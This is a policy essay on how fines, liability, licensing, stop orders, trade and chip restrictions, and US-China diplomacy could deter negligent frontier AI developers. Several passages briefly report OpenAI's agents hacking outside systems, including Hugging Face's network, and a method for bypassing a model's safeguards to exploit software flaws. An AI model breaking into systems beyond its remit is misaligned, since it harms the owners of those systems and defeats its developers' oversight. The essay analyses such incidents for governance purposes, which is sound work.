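New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026) allows the state's attorney general to seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident and breaking the developer's own safety framework. An earlier version, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422. Violations* (2026), set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million. According to AI Law Wiki, a bill introduced in January 2026 reduced them.

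Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. That is about $1 million every eight minutes.

*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model that has "intentionally or negligently" broken the EU's rules. The fine can be up to 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them and assess and reduce serious risks, so the Commission could fine one that negligently failed to do so. This is closer to a penalty for neglecting to understand a system than anything in New York's law.

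The table shows the largest gain that each fine could outweigh if a careless company had a one-in-five chance of paying the maximum.

| Fine | Maximum | Largest gain it could outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation | $1 million | $200,000 |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | $600,000 |
| New York, first violation under the earlier version | $10 million | $2 million |
| EU, company with a turnover of $10 billion | $300 million | $60 million |
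| EU, company with a turnover of $68 billion | $2.04 billion | $408 million |

The last row uses four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Even that fine would not quite deter the company in the example above. The EU's use of the previous year's turnover also favours companies that grow quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, about a twelfth of what it was a year later.

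The chance of detection may also be low. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

Under the EU rule, the Commission can also fine a company for refusing to provide documents or access to a model. This is useful because a refusal can be proved without an investigation. The maximum fine is the same as for the underlying offence, so a company has little to gain by hiding evidence and paying the fine for refusing.

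### Why a fine after a disaster comes too late

A company cannot pay more than it has, so raising a fine beyond that amount adds no deterrence. Suppose that skipping an investigation earns a company $500 million but creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that causes $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, twice the gain. But if the company has $100 billion and would lose all of it, its own expected loss is only $100 million, so it still expects to profit from taking the risk, even if the fine is $1 trillion.

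A court could instead impose large damages after smaller accidents, as the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024. If an AI system caused $10 million of damage in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer had taken. The developer would then have a reason to study its system before anything worse happened. But judges would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not occur, and experts would disagree widely about that chance.

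Liability can apply even to failures that regulators did not foresee. Victims can bring evidence that no inspector looked for, and a court can decide afterwards what a careful developer would have done. New York's law gives victims no new right to sue, but it doesn't forbid lawsuits on other legal grounds. Under Anthropic's June framework, complying with federal rules would not by itself protect a developer from liability.

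Licences apply before harm occurs and require the developer to come to the regulator, so a missing safety test is much easier to notice than in a random inspection. A developer could still conceal a bad result. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, participation would at first be voluntary and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The body would resemble FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The article compares the danger of industry funding to that of credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the companies whose products they rated.

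Stop orders can cost a company far more than fines do. If a new model would bring in $30 million a day, a 90-day delay costs $2.7 billion in lost or postponed sales, slightly more than the fine needed in the first example. The developer also loses ground to its rivals, which is what it cut corners to avoid. The EU already has a power of this kind. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market.

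Anthropic has suggested that an American agency could ban a developer from releasing further models until it corrected a violation and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Fines would rise with global revenue and with repeated violations. To protect developers from arbitrary orders, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court, or let it act only on listed violations and not on its own assessment of a model's risk. The second limit, however, could prevent the agency from acting on a danger that an outside evaluator had missed.

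### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly a government can stop a model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company received it at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, it turned both models off for everyone.

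The government was concerned about a method of bypassing the models' safeguards and using the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. It also said it had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the American and British governments and with private organisations.

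The Commerce Department based the order on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the worldwide licence requirement unprecedented. The department had previously held that using software remotely was not an export, and a bill before Congress would have explicitly given it the power to control remote use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order cancelled.

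On 26 June, the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Aaj News, says the controls on both models ended less than three weeks after the order. Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

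An interruption like this can cost more than any fine in the table except the EU's largest. A company with revenue of $185 million a day would lose about $1.8 billion if that revenue halved for 19 days. The government did not need an international body, a new law or proof of negligence.

But an order can harm a firm without deterring neglect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* points out that the government did not publish its order or explain what Anthropic should have done differently. An official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). A critic quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was using regulation to hurt a company it had been feuding with. If developers believe that the government issues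 orders for political reasons, they will put more effort into their relations with the government than into their models.

The order may still have made developers more cautious. On the day of the partial exemption, another developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government and would release them first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the voluntary American framework now works as a licensing system. Developers have a stronger reason to consult the government before a release, but they would come to understand their models better only if officials asked the right questions.

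### Modelling sanctions and rewards

Sanctions can also discourage risks worth taking. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled this problem as a race between two developers for a large prize. A careful developer pays for precautions in every round. A careless one skips them and moves faster by a factor of s, but has a probability p of losing everything in a disaster. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better, so a profitable strategy spreads.

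Suppose that s is 1.5 and p is 0.5, and that the prize is so large that other income hardly matters. If two careful developers each earn an average of 50 per round, the payoffs are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer earns | 50 | 0 |
| Careless developer earns | 75 | 37.5 |

A careless developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize of 100 and reaches it 1.5 times as fast, but keeps it only half the time, so its payoff is 100 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 75. A developer does better by being careless whatever its rival does, yet two careless developers do worse than two careful ones.

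The dilemma exists only when p is between about 33 and 78 per cent here. Two careful developers do better than two careless ones when p is above the lower threshold, 1 − 1/s, but carelessness still spreads unless p exceeds the upper threshold, 1 − 1/(3s). Sanctions could make everyone better off within this range. Below it, the developers as a group gain from moving fast.

Han and colleagues then added careful developers who punish a careless rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it. Punishing also slows the punisher. Between 33 and 78 per cent, punishment reduced carelessness, and strong sanctions could work even if they slowed both sides equally. Below 33 per cent, sanctions that slowed the punisher a little and the target a lot also suppressed carelessness, although the group would have gained from carelessness. Han and colleagues call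 this over-regulation.

Han and colleagues also tested rewards, in which one careful developer speeds up another by sharing staff or knowledge. Rewards did not cause over-regulation. But when the risk was between 33 and 78 per cent, they usually reduced carelessness less than sanctions did, unless they were large and sped up the recipient much more than they slowed the giver. The researchers therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when it is clearly dangerous.

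In the paper's numerical examples, developers shared an income of 4 per round from ordinary products, while the final prize was worth an average of 100 per round. Letting an authority catch careless developers and take their earnings for that round hardly changed the results. A fine based on current revenue may likewise fail to deter a company that expects a far larger reward for winning the race.

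The model behind the warning about over-regulation assumes that a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk, which does not suit catastrophic risks. With s at 1.5, the group gains from carelessness even at a 30 per cent chance of disaster, but few people would accept a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe affecting everyone in return for faster AI. If the model counted the public's losses, sanctions would start to help at a much lower risk. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that most such models assume a single winner, whereas several AI companies might prosper side by side.

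A regulator could avoid some over-regulation by punishing only developers who break a promise to be careful. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) used a later version of the model in which developers could choose whether to make each other this promise. Rivals or an outside institution could punish those who broke it, while those who had not promised remained free to take risks. This produced more careful behaviour in the dilemma range than sanctions alone, without suppressing useful risk-taking elsewhere. Careful developers had a reason to promise because they took precautions only when their rival had promised too.

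New York's law uses a similar idea by penalising developers that break their own safety frameworks. Unlike the developers in the model, large developers in New York must publish a framework, but they can largely choose what to promise. A company that expects a fine can therefore make vaguer promises. An international body could prevent this by setting minimum commitments, but it would once again have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

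Experiments suggest that people may not respond to risk as neatly as they do in the models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game, devised by Domingos and Han, in which unsafe development moves a player forward 1.5 steps per round and safe development moves them one. The game lasts nine rounds on average, after which players who made unsafe choices may lose everything. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were much more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, while raising the maximum risk of losing everything had no statistically significant effect. A short game is weak evidence about large companies, but it suggests that a heavier penalty may achieve less than assurance that rivals are also being careful.

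### Shutting states out of markets

An international body can't easily fine a state, and a fine may not deter a state that values a lead in AI for reasons other than money. But the body can give other states grounds to restrict trade. Three existing arrangements work this way.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts countries with weak controls on money laundering on a "grey list", and the most serious cases on a blacklist. It has no power to punish anyone, but banks check transactions with grey-listed countries more closely, which makes business there slower and more expensive. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its annual output. For a country with an output of $400 billion, that is about $30 billion.

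A country on the FATF's grey list receives a plan of specific reforms and leaves the list when it has completed them. Pakistan spent four years on the list and completed 34 required actions before it came off in 2022. The penalty is costly, but the government knows what it has to do to end it. The penalty's weakness is that the FATF mainly examines laws and institutions, and a country can pass good laws but enforce them poorly.

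The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' aviation regulators meet international standards. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines cannot add new flights to the United States, even if the airlines are safe. Mexico failed in May 2021, and its airlines could not add US flights until it passed in September 2023. A business losing customers this way has a strong reason to press its government to fix the regulator.

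The same pressure could work for AI. Careful developers would suffer along with careless ones if their country lost its certification, so they might lobby their government for stricter supervision.

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Members stopped importing the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports from non-members of certain products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers in member countries. Members also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals, and every country eventually joined.

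When Russia announced in 1995 that it could not meet the Montreal Protocol's deadline for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals, the treaty's members limited its exports and donors paid for factory closures. Russia stopped making the chemicals in 2000. Help mattered as much as punishment because Russia had a practical problem that a fine would have made worse. A country whose AI regulator lacked trained staff might be in the same position.

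Violations of the ozone treaty were easier to detect than neglect by AI developers would be. In 2018, scientists measuring the air found unexpected emissions of a banned chemical, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after China acted against illegal producers. Regulators have no comparable measurement of the outside world that would show whether a developer has failed to investigate its model.

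Trager and colleagues propose banning trade in goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. Experience with the Montreal Protocol suggests that such a ban would be hard to enforce. Its members considered banning goods made with ozone-destroying chemicals but no longer containing them, such as some electronics, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Customs officers would likewise struggle to tell whether an uncertified AI system had helped to design a car's parts. Blocking direct access to the AI system would be far easier.

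### Denying advanced chips

Chips are easier to control than goods made with AI. Belfield notes that each good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Governments could also use chip controls against a single company, by letting only developers that accept oversight accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. This would avoid penalizing careful companies in the same country as a negligent one.

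A state that loses access to new chips keeps its old ones, so the penalty grows slowly. Suppose a state has 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power and adds none, while everybody else's doubles each year. After three years its share would be about 1.4 per cent, a serious loss for a government that wants to lead in AI or sell AI services abroad.

Denying a state new chips does not make its existing projects safe. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, then after three years the state's old chips could train a model that would have needed 27 times as many chips at the start. Chip denial would deter a state that cares about keeping up, but it would do much less to stop one that already has enough chips to build a dangerous system.

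Withholding chips also deters neglect only if it depends on the state's conduct. A threat to withhold chips that China already cannot buy has little force, but an offer to lift some restrictions in return for effective supervision would have more. The exporting countries would then have to let a rival buy chips with military uses, and they would need confidence that they could stop the sales if China broke the rules.

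Broad denial of chips also hurts those who impose it. Chipmakers lose sales, and the excluded state has a stronger reason to build its own industry. If it succeeds, the exporters lose their power to punish it. A short, conditional ban would therefore be more useful than a permanent one, but a government under pressure from domestic critics may find it hard to lift.

### Who would punish the most powerful states?

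The states with the most advanced AI, the United States and China, are also the hardest to punish because each could veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. Market penalties do not need the council's approval, which is one reason to base an AI agreement on them.

The United States has great influence over the chip market, and American companies design most of the leading chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in theory withhold the manufacturing, machines and memory that those companies need, but all three depend on the United States for military protection and would lose one of their largest markets. The Dutch machines, made by ASML, also contain American parts. If an agreement relied on withholding chips as a penalty, the United States could easily end up punishing other countries without facing punishment itself.

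China has some power to retaliate against the United States. In 2025, during a trade dispute between the two countries, it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Each country later suspended some of its measures. Both governments had used trade restrictions as bargaining tools. If they did so within an AI agreement, other members could not easily tell a penalty for neglect from ordinary economic pressure.

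Existing regimes also treat powerful states more gently. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist Russia despite Ukraine's repeated requests. FATF members decide by consensus, and many trade with Russia.

Automatic penalties would prevent a single ally of the accused state from blocking punishment. States could agree beforehand that a certain finding suspends chip deliveries for 90 days unless a large majority votes to continue them. The accused state could still leave the agreement, as North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the others would have to decide whether to confront it. For the United States and China, the most effective penalty may simply be that the other side stops complying. If both benefit from the agreement, this gives each a reason to comply, but punishing a violation would also restart the AI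 race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think that rival states could restrain each other without an institution. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to gain permanent dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying.

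A rival could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that damage a training run. If those failed, it could openly attack the power supply or cooling of a data centre, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this kind of deterrence already exists because large data centres are so vulnerable. They want states to make it more stable by making clear what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

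The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because the other could destroy it in return. This form of deterrence has an advantage over a treaty because it does not depend on goodwill. A state that expects a rival's victory to threaten its survival has a strong motive to act, even without a United Nations vote.

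Critics have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence, in which each side responds to an attack it can see. Here a state would have to attack first, based on its judgement of how close its rival was to a decisive advance. Peter Wildeford, now of the AI Policy Network, doubted that states could observe each other's progress well enough or be confident that sabotage would work. In a 2025 commentary for RAND, an American research organisation, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised further doubts, including whether a state would risk war with a nuclear-armed rival over its data centres.

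A rival would stop a dangerous project only if it noticed the project in time, decided to attack and succeeded. These chances multiply, as do the chances of detecting and proving neglect. If they were 50, 40 and 50 per cent respectively, the project would face only a 10 per cent chance of being stopped. Better surveillance would raise that figure, but it might also lead a frightened government to attack a harmless project.

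Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence often works without perfectly clear limits. States have avoided some actions because they were unsure how a rival would respond. This fairly answers the demand for an exact threshold, but uncertainty is more dangerous when both sides may have only weeks to decide.

Sabotage is also badly suited to punishing neglect. A rival would attack because a project was powerful, and a careful project can be just as powerful as a careless one. Suppose a government orders its developers to spend six extra months studying a model. If rivals are threatening sabotage, those months give them more time to find and attack the project, so the government might instead hide the work and rush to finish it, with fewer outside evaluators and less time to investigate strange results.

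## What international oversight exists now, and would the United States and China accept more?

Outside the European Union, no international body can punish an AI developer or inspect one without its consent. Existing bodies review research, hold meetings, compare tests and record promises. A stronger body would need the consent of the United States and China, which agreed in September 2026 to warn each other of serious AI incidents. They have not agreed to inspections or limits on development.

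### What the existing bodies can do

The United Nations has two bodies for AI. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The General Assembly adopted the panel's mandate in August 2025. The mandate covers only non-military AI, and the panel's reports may not prescribe policies. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

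The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, when the panel presented a preliminary report. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces the Dialogue and the panel partly to *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory group. The group did not recommend an international AI agency at that stage, but it thought governments might need an institution with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated.

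Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI models. A network of these institutes started in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests. Most depend on developers to provide the models, and Britain's has no legal right to enter a company or stop a release. The EU is the exception, because its AI Office can demand information and the European Commission can impose fines.

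Other arrangements are weaker or narrower. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes companies' answers to a voluntary questionnaire on how they manage AI risks. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but it leaves each country to supervise its own companies and exempts national security.

The newest agreement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the first to sign, while the United States, China, Google and Meta were not. Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders,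 according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He also argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market. If enough countries adopted that idea, breaking the promise would cost a company a lot of money, whereas now it only does some damage to its reputation.

| Body or agreement | What it does | Can it inspect developers? | Can it punish them? |
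|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assesses research | No | No |
| Global Dialogue | Brings governments and others together each year | No | No |
| Network of national institutes | Compares tests and runs joint ones | Only by agreement, unless a member's own law allows more | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Reviews the science | No | No |
| Paris Call | Records promises about testing and incident alerts | Only by agreement | No |

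### The call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. There, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year an international framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His outline includes shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models.

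Guterres also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Reports of near misses, such as the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw before the attack on Hugging Face, would be especially useful for detecting neglect.

The framework would probably have little force. A few days before the summit, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said it was "not a treaty" and "not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety systems. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that the organisers planned no negotiated agreement and no discussion of military AI. Unless a treaty or national laws required access, independent overseers could examine only the developers that agreed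 to it.

A year is also very little time. Governments committed to creating the UN panel and the Global Dialogue in September 2024, and the dialogue first met 22 months later, even though neither body had powers that a state might fear. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the UN had not chosen his successor by the day after the summit. In a report carried by The Express Tribune, the news agency AFP called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

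Guterres has since asked for more than exchanges of information. On 24 November he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he also wanted AI companies to be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. The United States and China could do the most to bring this about, and both can veto the council's decisions.

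### The American position

The American government has repeatedly rejected international control of AI. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House objected to burdensome international rules and vague codes of conduct, and promised to counter Chinese influence in the bodies that write them. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

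President Donald Trump took the same position in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. He said AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports of his next remark differ. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. He would presumably resist strict American laws too if he opposes all robust regulation, but could accept them if he objects only to the globalist kind.

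At home, Trump prefers voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 he signed an executive order calling for a framework under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But later that month the government also used compulsion, cutting off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

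On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document, including a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

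- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from entering other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

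These four layers might have caught some of the failures behind the Hugging Face incident, but a company could have all of them and still not understand its models.

The chain of reporting also ends inside the company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee could overrule such executives, but directors also answer to owners who may lose money if a launch is delayed.

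The accord creates no legal duties. Trump described it as "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress did so, American negotiators could ask China to match those rules. However, none of the four layers lets another country check that American companies comply.

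### China's position

China's leaders have publicly supported an international AI institution since 2023. That October, they backed talks within the UN on creating one as part of their Global AI Governance Initiative. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Its announced purposes were to promote joint innovation, help developing countries gain access to AI, and coordinate rules and technical standards, and did not include inspecting developers or punishing states.

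President Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In Shenzhen he urged China and the United States to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). As reported, neither appeal included support for the slowdown that Amodei and other Western company leaders had called for in September. Xi also told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was an engine of growth and encouraged them to use more of it.

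Governments can accept an international institution more easily than inspections by it. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval, and an international inspectorate would probably need special permission to examine a Chinese model. In its 2023 initiative, China also opposed exclusive groups of countries and the use of technological monopolies or unilateral coercion to disrupt AI supply chains. It has therefore already objected in principle to withholding chips, the most practical penalty that researchers have proposed.

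China also risks little by calling for international rules while the United States refuses them. An organisation in Shanghai would give China more influence over standards, and nobody has yet asked it to open a data centre to inspectors in return. American negotiators could test the offer by proposing a small reciprocal inspection, such as one visit to a data centre in each country.

American policy also gives China reasons for distrust. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reported that, days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips. Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that a safety agreement would become another way to hold their companies back.

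### The September state visit and the incident channel

During Xi's three-day visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China committed to holding a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and to setting up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House had announced that the leaders agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement used "AI".

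The visit produced no major breakthroughs. But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stable relations more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

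On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, as well as warnings about serious incidents. But a week later, nobody had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen describes no specific safety mechanism.

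Even a simple communication channel can be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It did not limit weapons, but it let leaders explain their actions quickly. During the Six-Day War of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship and would not join the fighting.

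If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital's network in July instead of Hugging Face's, Chinese officials might have taken it for an American cyberattack. A message within hours explaining that a test had gone wrong could have prevented retaliation, if they believed it. But the American government could have sent that message only if OpenAI had known what its agents were doing, and the company took weeks to explain their behaviour. A hotline therefore works best when developers understand their systems, but it puts little pressure on them to do so.

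### When each side would gain from joining

The United States and China are more likely to accept inspection and a slower pace if neither expects to gain by racing ahead while the other holds back. Countries, like companies, can face a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither has a reason to hold back, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, a country prefers restraint as long as its rival is restrained too. The name comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but are each tempted to leave and catch a hare alone. In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis used both games to analyse arms races.

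The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed. "Restrains" means a country slows down and accepts inspection. The two games differ only in the payoff for racing while the other country restrains.

| This country | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Restrains | 8 | 4 |
| Races | Races | 3 | 3 |
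| Restrains | Races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both held back. In the stag hunt, the better choice depends on how likely a country thinks its rival is to hold back. If that probability is p, restraint yields 6p on average and racing yields 4p + 3(1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above 60 per cent.

The value of racing alone depends on how dangerous the resulting AI would be to the country that builds it. Suppose a safe lead is worth 10 and a disaster is worth 0. If racing alone carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster, its average value is 8, as in the prisoner's dilemma. At 60 per cent, its value falls to 4, as in the stag hunt. The game changes at 40 per cent, where racing alone and joint restraint are both worth 6. These numbers are only illustrative, and a fuller model would also lower the payoff when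 both countries race. But a government that fears losing control of its own AI has more to gain from an agreement.

Both governments would have to share that fear. If one believes it would benefit from racing while the other holds back, it will race regardless, and the other will race too because it cannot expect restraint. Trump has described AI as almost completely good, which suggests that he thinks a disaster is unlikely. Xi has put more emphasis on human control, but a speech is weak evidence of what a government would give up.

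Research on understanding AI could make the United States and China either more or less willing to restrain AI development. If researchers showed convincingly that frontier models had dangerous hidden aims, both governments would have a stronger reason to hold back. If researchers instead found a reliable way to control the models, pursuing a lead would be safer and therefore more tempting.

Inspection would help in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, it deters cheating. Suppose inspectors have a probability q of catching a secret project early enough for the other country to resume racing, which leaves the cheat with 3 instead of 8. Cheating is then worth 8 − 5q on average, which is less than the 6 from complying if q is above 40 per cent. In the stag hunt, neither country wants to race if the other is restrained, so inspection is useful mainly for reassurance. In both games, checks that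 are far from perfect could help, so even limited verification of chips and data centres is valuable.

The United States leads China in both computing power and models. An agreement that froze both countries at their present level would preserve that lead, so it would appeal to Washington much more than to Beijing. An agreement that stopped development of only the most advanced models would let Chinese developers catch up. To attract both sides, an agreement might have to slow development of the most advanced models and relax chip controls somewhat, which the United States could reverse if China broke the rules.

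A lead also makes it safer for a country to cooperate first. Jervis argued that a state can risk cooperating if it would survive being cheated. A country seven months ahead could pause for one month to show good faith and still be in front. But if recursive self-improvement made a lead of a few weeks decisive, neither country could safely pause that long.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, a technology in which it led the world. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to a new UN commission.

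The plan grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which advisers including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written that spring. They doubted that inspection alone would work, partly because inspectors would know less than the scientists they watched. They therefore wanted an international authority to own or manage uranium mines and dangerous plants, and to do its own research so that its staff would know enough to recognise a violation. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem, and the joint laboratory that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose could help solve it in a similar way.

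Baruch added penalties for states that broke the rules, and the permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to veto these penalties. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working.

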